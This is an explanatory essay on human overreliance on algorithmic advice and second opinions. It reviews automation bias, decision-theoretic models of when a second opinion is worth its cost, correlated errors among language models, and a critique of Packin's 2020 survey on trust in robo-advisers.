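# Algorithmic advice and human second opinions: the evidence on overreliance

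## Second opinions, algorithmic advice and overreliance: the terms

Algorithmic advice is a recommendation that software produces and that a person is free to accept or reject. The software may be a fixed scoring rule, a route planner or a chatbot. Research on how people respond to such advice grew out of two opposite worries. Psychologists who study judgement feared that people would take too little of the advice. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, trace that fear to the psychologist Paul Meehl, whose 1954 book describes experts' scepticism that simple formulas predicted better than they did. Researchers who studied pilots and plant operators feared instead that people would rely on the machine and stop checking their other instruments.

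In *Consumer Finance and AI*, the legal scholar Nizan Geslevich Packin (2020) extended the operators' problem to ordinary consumers. Packin argues that people hand decisions to algorithms and regard them as better experts than humans, so they no longer want to ask for a second opinion, and that they keep deferring to an algorithm even after it has made mistakes.

A robo-adviser is an online service whose software recommends how to invest a client's savings. If it recommends that an investor put 60% of her savings into the stock market, she can accept the advice, reject it, or seek a second opinion. A second opinion is a further judgement on the same question, which a person seeks after receiving a first one. The investor could get one from a human financial adviser or a rival robo-adviser. Packin argues that second opinions need not come from people and that in some circumstances it is better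 if they do not.

### Five things in one claim

Packin's claim combines five separate things. The investor may prefer the robo-adviser to a human adviser, follow its recommendation, or keep trusting it after it makes a mistake. She may also skip verification (checking the advice against any other source, human or not) or help-seeking (asking another person for information, feedback or assistance). Many people no doubt do several of these at once, but a study that measures one of them does not automatically measure the others.

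People's preference for an adviser is a poor guide to whether they follow its advice. Himmelstein and Budescu (2023), in *Preference for human or algorithmic forecasting advice*, found that people's stated preference for human or algorithmic advice did not affect how far the advice persuaded them. In two geopolitical forecasting experiments in *The impact of hybrid human–algorithm advice and cost on advice solicitation* (2025), participants had to pick an adviser before they could revise a forecast. They tended to pick advisers that combined human and algorithmic input, but their revisions did not differ by the source they had picked. The choice of measure may even reverse a finding. Earlier studies disagreed about whether feedback on results turns people towards human forecasts or away from them. Harvey and De Baets, in *Factors affecting preferences between judgmental and algorithmic forecasts*,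 suspected that this was because the studies on one side had asked people to choose a forecast, while those on the other had measured how people took advice.

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to avoid an algorithm, especially after seeing it err, even when it does better than the alternative. The term comes from experiments that Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey published in 2015, in which people who had watched an algorithm make errors became less willing to choose it. Logg and colleagues point out that participants in the control conditions chose the algorithm more often than a human estimate, so the experiments do not show a general distrust of algorithms, though other researchers often cite them as proof of one.

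Trust is an attitude, while relying on advice and checking it are behaviors. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) defines trust as a willingness to make oneself vulnerable to an adviser, and reliance as doing what the adviser recommends. People may therefore take advice from a system they have reservations about. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, the psychologist Linda Skitka describes students who used a monitoring aid in a simulated cockpit and underestimated its reliability, putting it at about 81% when it was 94%. They still left the aid unchecked, and missed far more of the events it failed to announce than students working without any aid.

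Finally, a person can check advice without asking anybody, so evidence that people ask each other less would not show that they check less. The investor might read the fund's prospectus or try a second robo-adviser, and a survey of how often people consult human advisers would count her as someone who no longer seeks advice. She might also ask a person without getting an independent check, for example by phoning a broker who reads her the output of the same software.

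### What makes a second opinion independent

A second opinion is independent if its source forms it without seeing the first opinion and that source's errors are not tied to the first source's errors. Packin's opening story shows why the second condition matters. A traveller on the way to a train consults the navigation app Waze, which offers one route of fifty minutes and another of seventy. Fifty minutes is too slow, so the traveller opens Google Maps and gets the same predictions. Google Maps is not an independent second opinion, because Google owns Waze and has integrated the two, which the traveller does not know. The taxi driver, who has just come from the station, knows that the police are about to reopen a closed street and that the "seventy-minute" route will take thirty minutes.

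Suppose two robo-advisers each give unsuitable advice to one client in ten. If their errors are unrelated, both will give unsuitable advice to the same client only one time in a hundred, so their agreement is reassuring. If they run the same model on the same data, they will both give unsuitable advice to the same one in ten clients, and their agreement adds no information.

People respond to agreement between advisers. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answered questions with help from AI systems, and wrong AI advice led them to abandon an initially correct answer only 1.7% of the time. When two AIs agreed on a wrong answer, that figure rose above 10%. These figures do not show whether the teams considered how the two systems had come to agree.

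The condition about seeing the first opinion applies mostly to human reviewers. European data protection law provides for human review of some automated decisions, but Packin doubts that the review helps much if the reviewer has already seen the algorithm's answer. She compares such a reviewer to a juror told to disregard inadmissible evidence.

### Automation bias and automation complacency

Writers on advice often borrow two terms from research on operators of automated systems, and often confuse them. One is automation bias, which Kathleen Mosier, Skitka and their colleagues introduced in studies of flight crews. It means using a machine's output as a substitute for looking for and weighing other information. Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach (2024), in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, quote that group's formal definition, in which cues from the machine serve as a "heuristic replacement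 for vigilant information seeking and processing".

Skitka distinguishes two kinds of error that follow from it. People make an omission error when they miss a problem because the automated aid did not detect it. They make a commission error when they follow an automated directive without checking it against other available information, or despite information that contradicts it. Our investor makes a commission error if she puts 60% of her savings into shares on the software's recommendation, although her own records show that she needs the money for a house next spring. She makes an omission error if the service fails to warn her that her portfolio has drifted from the agreed mix and she therefore misses the drift, although her statement clearly shows it.

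Automation complacency means monitoring an automated system less than one should, and so missing its failures or noticing them late. How much one should monitor is hard to define. Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, report that some researchers infer complacency only when an error has been missed, which is close to circular, while others compare a person's rate of checking with an optimal rate. It may be rational for someone with other work to check a very reliable system only occasionally. Complacency also seems to require other work. According to the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), it arises when manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention, in experts as well as novices.

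Complacency concerns the attention people give a system over time, and automation bias concerns what they base a decision on. *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, by Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, tests for the two separately, using incorrect advice to trigger automation bias and missing advice to expose complacency. The test is useful but does not quite fit Skitka's scheme, which also counts failing to notice an unannounced problem as automation bias. The two concepts therefore overlap in these omission errors. Commission errors, in which people follow incorrect advice, fit advice-taking better, because a person who receives a single recommendation has nothing to monitor. Complacency can apply to the investor only once she leaves the robo-adviser running and is supposed to monitor it.

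"Automation bias" is often used more loosely, especially in writing on law and policy. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, define it as the tendency to over-rely on an automated system and do not mention what the reliance replaces. Packin cites the stricter definition in a footnote, but her abstract uses the term for people's growing comfort in relying on algorithms, which is different from failing to look.

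### Overreliance and underreliance

Overreliance is following wrong advice when checking it or using one's own judgement would have done better. Underreliance is rejecting advice that is right. The distinction comes from a 1997 paper by Parasuraman and Riley, who called overreliance on automation "misuse" and underreliance "disuse". Researchers study underreliance less, though *The Decision to Verify* (2026) argues that it can do as much harm.

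A high rate of following is not in itself overreliance, because the rate mixes good advice with bad. In an experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an AI gave correct advice in 75% of trials, and participants overrode it in 30.5%. Broken down by whether the advice was right, the trials divide like this:

| Share of all trials | Advice right | Advice wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Participant followed it | 54.2% | 15.3% |
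| Participant overrode it | 20.8% | 9.7% |

Participants thus followed the AI 69.5% of the time, which could be read as either deference or stubbornness. They accepted about three-fifths of the wrong advice and rejected more than a quarter of the right advice. Overall, they responded correctly in 63.9% of trials, whereas following every recommendation would have made them correct in 75%.

Even the 15.3% is only an upper limit on overreliance, since some of those participants may have had no way of knowing better. Researchers disagree on how to count such cases. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies and found that about half use what they call the traditional view, which counts anyone who accepts wrong advice as over-relying. This includes people who would have been wrong anyway. Nearly all the rest count only people who had the right answer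 and switched to the machine's wrong one, which leaves out, for example, an investor who had no opinion of her own but could have found the error in five minutes.

To apply these terms, someone must be able to tell whether the advice was wrong. This is usually possible eventually for a diagnosis or a forecast. It is harder for investment advice, since sound advice can lose money, and for advice on careers or relationships there may be no agreed standard at all. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) treats this difficulty as especially serious for chatbots.

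### Measuring how far advice moves people

Much of the laboratory evidence comes from the judge-advisor experiment, in which a person answers a question, receives advice, and may then revise the answer. The first answer is what makes the method useful. Without it, a researcher who sees a person agree with the machine cannot tell whether the machine changed that person's mind. When the answers are numbers, the usual measure is the weight of advice, the share of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that a person moves:

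weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Logg and colleagues, for example, asked people to guess someone's weight from a photograph and then gave them the advice "163 pounds". A person who changed their guess from 143 to 152 pounds moved 9 of the 20 pounds toward the advice, giving the advice a weight of 0.45. A weight of 0 means that the person ignored the advice, and 1 means that they adopted it fully. The measure is undefined when the first guess equals the advice.

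In that experiment, everyone received the same number as advice, but some participants read that an algorithm had produced it and others that it came from other people. They gave the advice an average weight of 0.45 when it was attributed to an algorithm and 0.30 when it was attributed to people. Logg and colleagues named this pattern algorithm appreciation, which means giving advice more weight when it is said to come from an algorithm than from a person. The pattern is not evidence of overreliance. The true answer was 164 pounds, so participants would have done better to move further toward the advice. As a general benchmark, someone who gets advice from one randomly chosen person should usually average the two estimates, which gives the advice a weight of 0.5, but people typically give it only 0.30 to 0.35.

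The standard design has a more basic limit as a test of Packin's claim. The experimenter gives participants one piece of unrequested advice and nobody else to consult, so they cannot choose whether to seek a second opinion. The design also requires participants to form a view before they receive the advice, which an investor opening an app may never do. The design fits chatbot conversations even less well because, as Ibrahim and colleagues note, the user and the chatbot go back and forth, and it becomes hard to tell which part of the final answer was the user's.

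### What each kind of evidence can answer

Theory can show when a second opinion is worth getting, and hence when skipping one is sensible, but not how often people skip one. A vignette, a short hypothetical scenario to which survey participants say how they would respond, can isolate the effect of a single word such as "stockbroker" or "automated". Packin's survey experiment used vignettes to ask about confidence and repeat use. The responses show only how people expect to behave. Merritt and colleagues, who also relied on hypothetical scenarios, concede that observing people's actual monitoring, for instance by tracking their eyes, would give stronger evidence.

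Controlled experiments can show how people respond to advice that the researcher knows to be right or wrong and, if the design lets participants check another source or ask someone else, whether they do so. Field studies can show whether professionals and customers behave the same way when they have something at stake, though other things usually change at the same time as the software. Opinion surveys reach far more people but depend on respondents' memory and candour. Accident reports describe failures to check and their consequences in great detail, but they cannot show how often such failures occur, because nobody writes a report when a crew checks another instrument in time.

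## When a second opinion is worth its cost, and why people may stop asking

A second opinion has value for a decision only if some answer it might give would change that decision. An investor who will follow her robo-adviser whatever a human adviser tells her gains nothing by asking, even if the human charges nothing. *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) measures information this way, by how much better a person could do with it than by making the best use of what she already has. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, use the same measure for what an AI adds to a person's own knowledge. It works equally well for what a human adds to an algorithm. Let v(A) be the most that the algorithm's advice can reduce her expected loss, and v(A, H) the most that the algorithm's and the human's advice can reduce it together.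 The human's opinion then adds

v(H | A) = v(A, H) − v(A)

An adviser, however skilled, adds nothing unless they know something the algorithm doesn't already take into account. If they do, they may add a good deal even if they are mediocre.

### One question, two advisers

Suppose the investor wants to know whether a particular fund suits her, and yes and no are equally likely at the outset. The robo-adviser is right 90% of the time, whether the correct answer is yes or no. A human adviser is right 80% of the time, and the human's errors are independent of the software's.

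The two disagree when exactly one of them is right. Only the algorithm is right in 18% of cases (0.9 × 0.2), and only the human in 8% (0.1 × 0.8). They therefore disagree in 26% of cases, and the algorithm is right in about 69% of those (0.18/0.26). The investor should follow the algorithm even when the human contradicts it. Since she would also follow it when the human agrees, the human's answer by itself doesn't improve her decision. If she sided with the human in every disagreement, her accuracy would fall from 90% to 80%.

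Her confidence does change, rising to 97% if the human agrees and falling to 69% if the human does not, and people seem to want that information for its own sake. In the surveys covered by *Patient-driven second opinions in oncology*, between 49% and 81% of patients gave confirmation or reassurance as a reason for seeking a second opinion. In *Second Opinions and Institutional Design*, the legal scholar Vermeule (2011) doubts that reassurance is a separate benefit. A patient whose second doctor confirms a fatal illness becomes more certain but is hardly reassured. Even good news should reassure her only if she has reason to think two opinions are more likely to be correct than one.

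But the algorithm's 90% accuracy is an average, and its accuracy may vary from case to case. Suppose that 80% of cases are easy and the algorithm gets 97.5% of them right, while 20% are hard and it gets only 60% of them right. Its average is still 90%. The human is right 80% of the time on both. On a hard case, the investor should follow the human, which raises her accuracy from 60% to 80%. If an error costs her L, the human's opinion on a hard case is worth 0.2 × L, so she should pay up to $2,000 for it when an error would cost $10,000. On an easy case, the opinion is still worth nothing, because the algorithm would be right in about 91% of disagreements and she should follow it anyway. She would be right 94% of the time overall if she asked only on hard cases.

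This depends on her recognising the hard cases. If she cannot, she has only the averages to go on and should follow the algorithm. Packin writes that people often rely on second opinions when the stakes are high, when experts disagree or there are many options, or when they dislike the advice and cannot judge its quality. High stakes mean a large L, and disagreement among experts is a reasonable sign of a hard case. Disliking the advice is a much weaker sign, since unwelcome advice may be sound.

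### Disagreement as an alarm

An investor who cannot tell hard cases from easy ones may still benefit from asking the human if she has a third option besides yes and no. Suppose she can commission a full review of her finances, which costs $1,500 and always finds the right answer. Reviewing every recommendation would lose money, because the algorithm errs 10% of the time and a review therefore saves her only $1,000 on average. She does better to order a review only when the human and the algorithm disagree, because the algorithm is wrong in 31% of those cases and a review then saves about $3,100 on average. The human's answer now determines whether she orders a review. On average, this policy prevents $800 of losses per recommendation and costs $390 in reviews, so the human's opinion is worth up to $410.

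The closer look may simply be another person. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, analyse a rule under which a human and a machine decide independently and a second human settles any disagreement. If p is the accuracy of each human and m that of the machine, and all three err independently, the rule is right with probability

pm + p(1 − m)p + (1 − p)mp

For the investor's advisers, this comes to 0.72 + 0.064 + 0.144 = 0.928. Two humans who are each worse than the algorithm would raise accuracy from 90% to 92.8%, and she would consult an average of 1.26 humans per case. *Appellate Panels and Second Opinions* proposes a similar way for courts to use fewer judges, in which one appellate judge reviews a ruling and another joins only if the first wants to reverse it.

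Real advisers have done worse than this arithmetic predicts. When Berger and colleagues applied the rule to six existing datasets, including skin cancer diagnoses and geopolitical forecasts, it did better than a majority vote of three humans but worse than the machine alone on every dataset. One reason is that the machines were more accurate than the people. Another is that the decisions were not independent. Humans agreed with each other and with the machine more often than their accuracies alone would explain.

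### Errors that advisers share

On a yes-or-no question, an independent adviser who is right 80% of the time contradicts 80% of the algorithm's errors, because any correct answer contradicts a wrong one. If the same adviser copied the algorithm half the time and answered independently the other half, they would contradict only 40% of the errors. Berger and colleagues model dependence in this way, with a "leader" whose answer the others repeat with a fixed probability.

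| Share of all cases | Independent human | Human who copies half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 72% | 81% |
| Only the algorithm right | 18% | 9% |
| Only the human right | 8% | 4% |
| Both wrong | 2% | 6% |

The two advisers now agree on a wrong answer three times as often. The copier is also right more often, 85% of the time instead of 80%, so a client who chose advisers by their accuracy would pick the wrong one for catching errors.

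Mistaking a copier for an independent adviser can leave the investor worse off than asking nobody. Suppose the full review costs only $500. Without a second opinion she should review every recommendation, since each carries an expected loss of $1,000. If the copier agrees with the algorithm and she treats this as independent confirmation, she puts the chance of an error below 3%, an expected loss of $270, and skips the review. The true chance is about 7%. On average she would spend $65 on reviews and lose $600 to errors that nobody flagged. That total of $665, plus the copier's fee, is more than the $500 she would spend by reviewing everything. Amin and colleagues call this mistake correlation neglect. They prove that it can cause informative AI advice to make people's decisions worse, which could never happen to someone who combined the evidence correctly.

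Advisers can make the same mistake without copying each other. Vermeule observes that consulting two doctors, or twelve, does not help if their common training included the same false belief. Hiding the first opinion from the second adviser prevents copying but does not correct errors from common training. Some cases are also hard for everybody. Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, cite a 1986 experiment that ran a million tests on each of 27 independently developed versions of a program. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser also give a hypothetical example in which clinicians err in 9.5% of cases and a diagnostic model errs in 7.5%. If the errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.71% of cases. If an audit finds both wrong in 1.5%, about twice as many, the hospital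 cannot count the model as an independent check, however accurate it is.

An AI system's second opinion can also echo the first. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a trial by Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), some clinicians pasted their own answers into an AI system along with the case. The system was instructed to analyse the case independently before considering those answers, but its output still contained all three of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time. When the AI answered first, its diagnoses overlapped completely with the clinicians' initial ones in only 3% of cases. The gap is large, though the comparison covers just 58 cases and the researchers thought of it after the trial. A doctor who wants a chatbot's independent opinion should probably leave her own diagnosis out of the prompt.

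Shared errors matter a great deal for Packin's proposal that rival algorithms could supply second opinions. She specifies algorithms "based on dissimilar data and assumptions", and concedes that users would need more transparency to know which these are. Language models from competing companies are a doubtful fit:

- In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of three models' forecasts (GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model) had an average correlation of 0.77, against a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.
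- *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models which got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions.
- Changing supplier may not help. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested models as judges of other models' work and found judges from different providers about as correlated as judges from the same one.

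Better models may not solve the problem either. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) cites an analysis of more than 350 language models in which the larger and more accurate ones had more highly correlated errors. A second opinion from a person may therefore be more useful than one from a second chatbot, even if the person is less accurate.

### When asking less makes sense

Second opinions take time and money, and they may leave a person unable to decide whom to believe. Vermeule quotes Samuel Johnson on the sick man whose two physicians differ and who cannot "lie down, and die between them". One German specialist interviewed for *Physicians' Perspectives on the Implementation of the Second Opinion Directive in Germany* likewise complained that when advice conflicts, the patient in the end cannot judge who is right. Such conflicts are common. *Teaching Shared Decision Making to Undergraduate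 Medical Students* cites a literature review in which second opinions failed to confirm the first in 12% to 69% of cases.

The benefit to weigh against these costs shrinks as the first adviser improves. Suppose the investor's first adviser is right 70% of the time. A second opinion from an independent human who is right 80% of the time is worth 0.1 × L to her, because she would follow that human in a disagreement. If an algorithm that is right 90% of the time replaces her first adviser, that human's opinion is worth nothing to her unless she can spot hard cases or pay for a closer look, so she is right to stop asking. If people seek fewer second opinions after a good algorithm arrives, that alone is therefore not evidence of the bias Packin describes.

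Asking for second opinions less often is a mistake when the investor can recognise a hard case and a human adviser would charge less than the improvement is worth, or when a disagreement would prompt a check worth more than it costs. It is also a mistake when the algorithm is less accurate than she thinks, which she may be unable to discover if she never compares its advice with anything else.

Packin would object that this calculation is too narrow. She argues that second opinions also benefit other people, because widespread conformity deprives the public of information and a society that accepts every prediction will attempt fewer things against the odds. The investor's own profit and loss does not include these benefits, so she may seek second opinions often enough for her own good but too rarely for society's. This supports subsidising or prompting second opinions, as Packin recommends,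 but it does not show that people who skip them are reasoning badly.

### Why people might ask too little

Patients seem to underuse second medical opinions despite their value, a puzzle that predates chatbots. Michael Halasy and a co-author, whose work appears on the blog Healthcare Economist, built a mathematical model of second opinions to explain it.

Packin's explanation is that people defer to the algorithm's authority, since second-guessing a superior expert appears pointless. In the worked example, this could happen even if the investor's only mistake is to believe that the algorithm is right 99% of the time, when the true figure is 90%. If the human contradicted it, she would still be 96% sure of the algorithm, and a $1,500 review would seem to save her only about $390. No answer the human could give would change what she does, so she does not ask. If this is the main reason people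 do not ask, accurate information about error rates should lead some of them to ask again.

Authority can keep people from seeking a second opinion when the first adviser is a doctor. *Second opinion opportunity declined* reports interviews with German patients facing elective surgery, in which those who trusted their physician generally did not consider a second opinion. Some of the cancer patients interviewed for *Health locus of control in cancer patient and oncologist decision-making* did not look for one because they saw their oncologist as a great authority. But the German patients had often known their doctor for years and valued being listened to, so people would need other reasons to treat software as an authority. Packin expects a weaker effect where people deal with nurses and doctors, whom they trust, than with bankers, whom they trust much less, so her theory is most likely to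 hold in consumer finance. Authority might also reduce the influence of second opinions that people do receive. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) raises the possibility that a peer's view will hardly change how someone uses an AI that she considers more competent than her peers.

Packin adds that second-guessing an algorithm is logistically difficult. She quotes Serge Egelman, whose gift card purchases kept triggering an automated fraud check. He called repeatedly, but the staff could not override it. Asking someone who cannot change the outcome has no value by the decision-theoretic test, and customers who stop asking for that reason are not deferring to the algorithm or the staff.

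People may also stop asking colleagues because they feel they already have enough help, even if they don't overrate the algorithm. *AI-Induced Social Erosion* (Chow, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey of service employees in China in which those who worked more with AI sought less help, apparently because they felt they had the resources to do their work. The survey cannot rule out that people who need less help take to AI more readily, but the paper's experiment with hypothetical scenarios also found weaker intentions to ask colleagues after AI-assisted work. If this explanation is right, telling people about the algorithm's error rate might do little, because an employee could consider her colleague the better judge and still not think to ask.

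Asking a person for help can carry social risks as well as a fee. Workplace researchers describe a "help-seeker's dilemma", in which help is useful but asking for it means admitting a need, and the asker may look less competent or end up owing a favour. Chow and colleagues cite an early study in which employees sought help sooner when they had more anonymity, which is consistent with embarrassment having held them back. They also cite research by Zhai and Qu, who found that people felt less indebted after getting help from AI than from colleagues, and later sought more help from AI.

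Concern about reputation, however, can make people either less or more likely to ask a colleague. In *AI changes how rookies seek help and adjust at work*, Zhao reports on a survey of more than 400 employees in their first six months at an organisation. Newcomers who mainly wanted to avoid looking incompetent were more likely to turn to AI. Those who wanted to stand out as competent were more likely to ask colleagues, perhaps because asking shows initiative. AI offers a private alternative, so it should reduce asking most among those anxious about looking incompetent, who may also have the most to learn from a colleague.

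Embarrassment can make it reasonable for an employee to skip a second opinion that her employer would pay for. On a hard case with $10,000 of the firm's money at stake, a colleague's view is worth $2,000 to the firm, but only the employee feels the embarrassment of asking. She might therefore decide not to ask, even if she judges the algorithm's accuracy perfectly.

### Why people might ask more

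Patients often seek a second opinion because they distrust the first. *Seeking a second medical opinion* reports a national survey in Israel in which the most common reason was doubt about the diagnosis or treatment, given by 38% of those who had sought one. If people distrust algorithms in the same way, algorithmic advice should lead more of them to consult a human. Algorithm aversion makes this plausible but does not establish it, because participants in the aversion experiments, as Packin describes them, could fall back on their own forecasts. Someone who rejects an algorithm in favor of their own judgment has not asked anyone else, so people can be averse to algorithms and still stop seeking second opinions.

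Algorithms also remove one obstacle to seeking a second opinion. Patients hesitate to ask for one partly because they worry about their relationship with their doctor, according to the review cited in *Teaching Shared Decision Making to Undergraduate Medical Students*. An investor can check a robo-adviser's recommendation with someone else without offending anyone.

People may also seek a second opinion to share responsibility for a decision that could go wrong. Nigel Harvey and Ilan Fischer put "sharing responsibility" in the title of a 1997 paper on why people take advice, alongside accepting help and improving judgement. A colleague can share the blame and software cannot, so someone who must answer for a decision has a reason to consult a person even if the algorithm is more accurate. This motive should be stronger for a loan officer or a doctor than for an investor risking her own savings.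 It need not produce a useful second opinion, since a colleague who merely approves the algorithm's answer shares the responsibility just as well as one who works through the case. It may even discourage asking. Vermeule notes that in public institutions, a second opinion that conflicts with the first can leave a decision with less legitimacy than a single opinion would have given it. An official who wants protection from blame may therefore not ask a colleague she suspects would disagree with the software.

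## The 2020 survey experiment on investment advice

Packin supported her theory with a survey experiment in consumer finance, where few researchers had studied whether people regard algorithms as experts. She tested whether people feel more comfortable with an algorithm than with a human expert, and whether they would use the algorithm again after its recommendation turned out badly.

### What Packin asked and found

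Packin recruited 800 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace where people do small tasks for pay. Each read one of four vignettes in which the respondent decides to invest part of her savings in the stock market and finds an adviser who makes recommendations. The adviser was either a "reputable stockbroker" or a "reputable online automated investment advisor", and the amount was either 15% or 60% of her savings. Packin varied the amount to see whether people would answer differently with more at stake.

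Respondents were then asked, "How confident are you that you got the best recommendation possible for your investment?" They answered on a five-point scale, with 1 the most favourable answer. Each respondent read about only one of the two advisers, so nobody compared them directly. The "preference" for algorithms in Packin's abstract is a difference between the answers of separate groups.

Packin ran separate regressions on the 404 people who had read about investing 15% and the 373 who had read about investing 60%, controlling for age, gender, social class, college education, race and political ideology. She also compared the average answers about the two advisers with a t-test, which estimates how easily chance alone could produce such a gap. People were significantly more confident in the automated adviser, and none of the demographic characteristics helped explain the difference.

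Next, the respondents learned that the investment "did not turn out as successful as you had hoped" and had lost 30% of its value. Packin asked how likely they were to use the same service again. Those with the automated adviser again gave more favourable answers. If the type of adviser made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 14 times in 10,000 (p = 0.0014).

Even a small gap can produce a small p-value. Packin's text does not give the average scores, and the two appendix tables are images with no readable means, but the p-value allows a rough estimate of the gap. If about 400 people answered for each adviser, the gap after the loss was a little over 0.2 standard deviations. With a gap that size, a randomly chosen person with the automated adviser would be more willing to return than a randomly chosen person from the other group about 56% of the time, compared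 with 50% if there were no difference.

### From confidence to second opinions

Packin did not ask whether respondents would seek a second opinion. She nevertheless writes that outsourcing decisions to algorithms and seeing them as superior experts is "associated with a decreased likelihood" of seeking one. She argues that people see the algorithm as an almost scientific authority, so they think second-guessing it is pointless and don't seek another opinion. The survey offers only indirect evidence for the first step of this argument, because people may have more confidence in an algorithm for other reasons, and no evidence for the later steps.

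The survey also did not measure whether people follow algorithmic advice, because it gave them none. The vignettes mention recommendations but not what they were. Packin describes the 15% and 60% as amounts the adviser recommended, but in the survey questions the respondent decides on the amount before finding the adviser.

Confidence in a recommendation is a poor substitute for the missing question of whether an investor would seek a second opinion. She may be just as confident when investing 60% of her savings as when investing 15%, but a second opinion is more useful to her when more is at stake. She might trust the robo-adviser and still ask someone else before committing most of her savings.

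The inference also needs a comparison with human advice, because people often skip second opinions there too. Packin herself cites a 2010 Gallup poll in which 70% of Americans were confident in their doctor's accuracy and only 29% felt the need to do their own research after receiving medical advice. She also cites research showing that many American homebuyers do not compare mortgage lenders, which costs the average homebuyer about $300 a year. Neither example shows that an algorithm made people less willing to look further. Asking both groups how likely they were to get another opinion before investing would have tested the claim directly.

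A survey of 1,300 investors by the consulting firm Accenture addressed that question more directly. According to InvestmentNews' *Millennials like blend of robo and human advice* (2017), many younger investors did not trust either computers or human advisers enough to take their advice without first consulting someone else. These answers, too, only show what people say they would do, but they don't suggest that investors stop seeking advice once software has made a recommendation.

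### Trust after a loss

In her abstract, Packin refers to "outright mistakes by the algorithm", but her respondents read only that the investment had lost 30%. Good advice can still lead to losses. American share prices fell by about a third in five weeks in early 2020, and an investor who lost 30% that spring would have learned little about their adviser from the loss. The follow-up question gave no information about the rest of the market, the length of the investment or the adviser's reasoning, so respondents could not tell whether anyone had made a mistake.

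Real investors do not always blame their advisers for a falling market. PLANADVISER's *Investors Less Likely to Heed Advice from Robo Advisers* reports that the market crisis at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic increased confidence and trust among clients of both robo-advisers and traditional advisers. Packin's respondents may likewise have blamed the market. If so, they were not forgiving the algorithm for an error, though this would not explain why they were more willing to return to the algorithm than to the broker.

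A further difficulty is that the follow-up compares levels of trust after the loss and cannot show which adviser lost more of it. The scores below are invented, on a scale where 5 means the most trust:

| Invented scores | Before the loss | After the loss | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | 4.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Stockbroker | 3.4 | 2.6 | 0.8 |
| Algorithm's lead | 0.6 | 0.4 | |

Here the algorithm loses more trust than the stockbroker but still ends up ahead, because it started further ahead. The difference between the two drops in trust equals the algorithm's lead before the loss minus its lead after it, in this case 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. Packin's result is therefore compatible with algorithm aversion in the sense of a steeper fall in trust after an error, which shrinks the algorithm's lead but need not eliminate it. The result is harder to reconcile with Andrew Prahl and Lyn Van Swol's experiment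 in *Humans less likely to return to an automated advisor* (2016), where, after bad advice, people were less willing to return to an automated adviser than to a human one.

The follow-up test compares two groups that had both just heard about a loss, though Packin describes it in a footnote as if it measured the effect of learning that the algorithm could be wrong. To measure the effect of the loss, she would have needed to include a group that heard of no loss or ask the same question before and after reporting the loss. She asked about confidence in the recommendation beforehand and about using the service again afterwards, so the difference between the two scores would not measure a fall in trust.

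Wealth Professional's *Investors may be more partial to having machines manage their portfolios*, a trade-press account of a column Packin wrote for *The Wall Street Journal*, mentions a second confidence rating after the loss. That rating would have made the calculation possible, but Packin's article does not report it. The p-values give only a hint. She reports 0.00% for the first question, which, taken at face value, implies a gap of nearly 0.3 standard deviations or more, compared with a little over 0.2 after the loss. The algorithm's lead may have shrunk, or participants may simply have answered the two questions differently.

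Maier, Menold and McComb (2022), in *The Relationship Between Performance and Trust in AI in E-Finance*, directly measured changes in trust during an investment simulation with a robo-adviser. The difference between the human's performance and the AI's was a moderate indicator of how trust changed, while the performance of either one alone was a weak indicator. Packin's respondents knew only that they had lost 30%, and had no other result to compare it with.

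### Stockbrokers, online workers and imaginary savings

Packin presents her results as a comparison between algorithms and human experts, but the only human in the vignettes is a stockbroker. She acknowledges that investment advice may come from brokers, insurance salespeople or registered investment advisers, and that the different rules governing them may affect the advice. She says she deliberately gave no further details about the human expert, but the word "stockbroker" may itself bring to mind someone who earns a commission on sales.

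Packin's explanation is that people see algorithms as a superior authority. But Wealth Professional quotes her as conceding that algorithms are free of the conflicts of interest that might sway a human, so a respondent who distrusts the broker's motives may prefer the algorithm without thinking it any cleverer. Packin also rules out lower cost or easier access as the reason for the preference, because respondents weren't told of either. But respondents given so little information are likely to rely on what they already know, and anyone who has heard of robo-advisers has probably heard that they are cheap.

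The result can reverse with a different human adviser. Dolan's *Simple anthropomorphism can make an AI advisor as trusted* (2026) describes a study in which people were far more willing to accept financial advice from a romantic partner than from an AI program. Few people would consider their partner a greater authority on investing, and the study attributes the preference mainly to emotional connection and the feeling that a partner cares.

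Packin notes that people who sign up to earn money from online surveys may already be more likely than the wider population to trust an algorithm. Gallup surveyed 1,019 American investors in May 2016, all with at least $10,000 in stocks, bonds or mutual funds, and found that 55% were not familiar with robo-advisers. Those who had heard at least a little about them rated human advisers higher on most of ten positive qualities. Packin assigned the descriptions of the adviser at random, so it is reasonable to attribute the gap among her respondents to those descriptions. Among people with substantial savings, the gap could be smaller or could favour human advisers.

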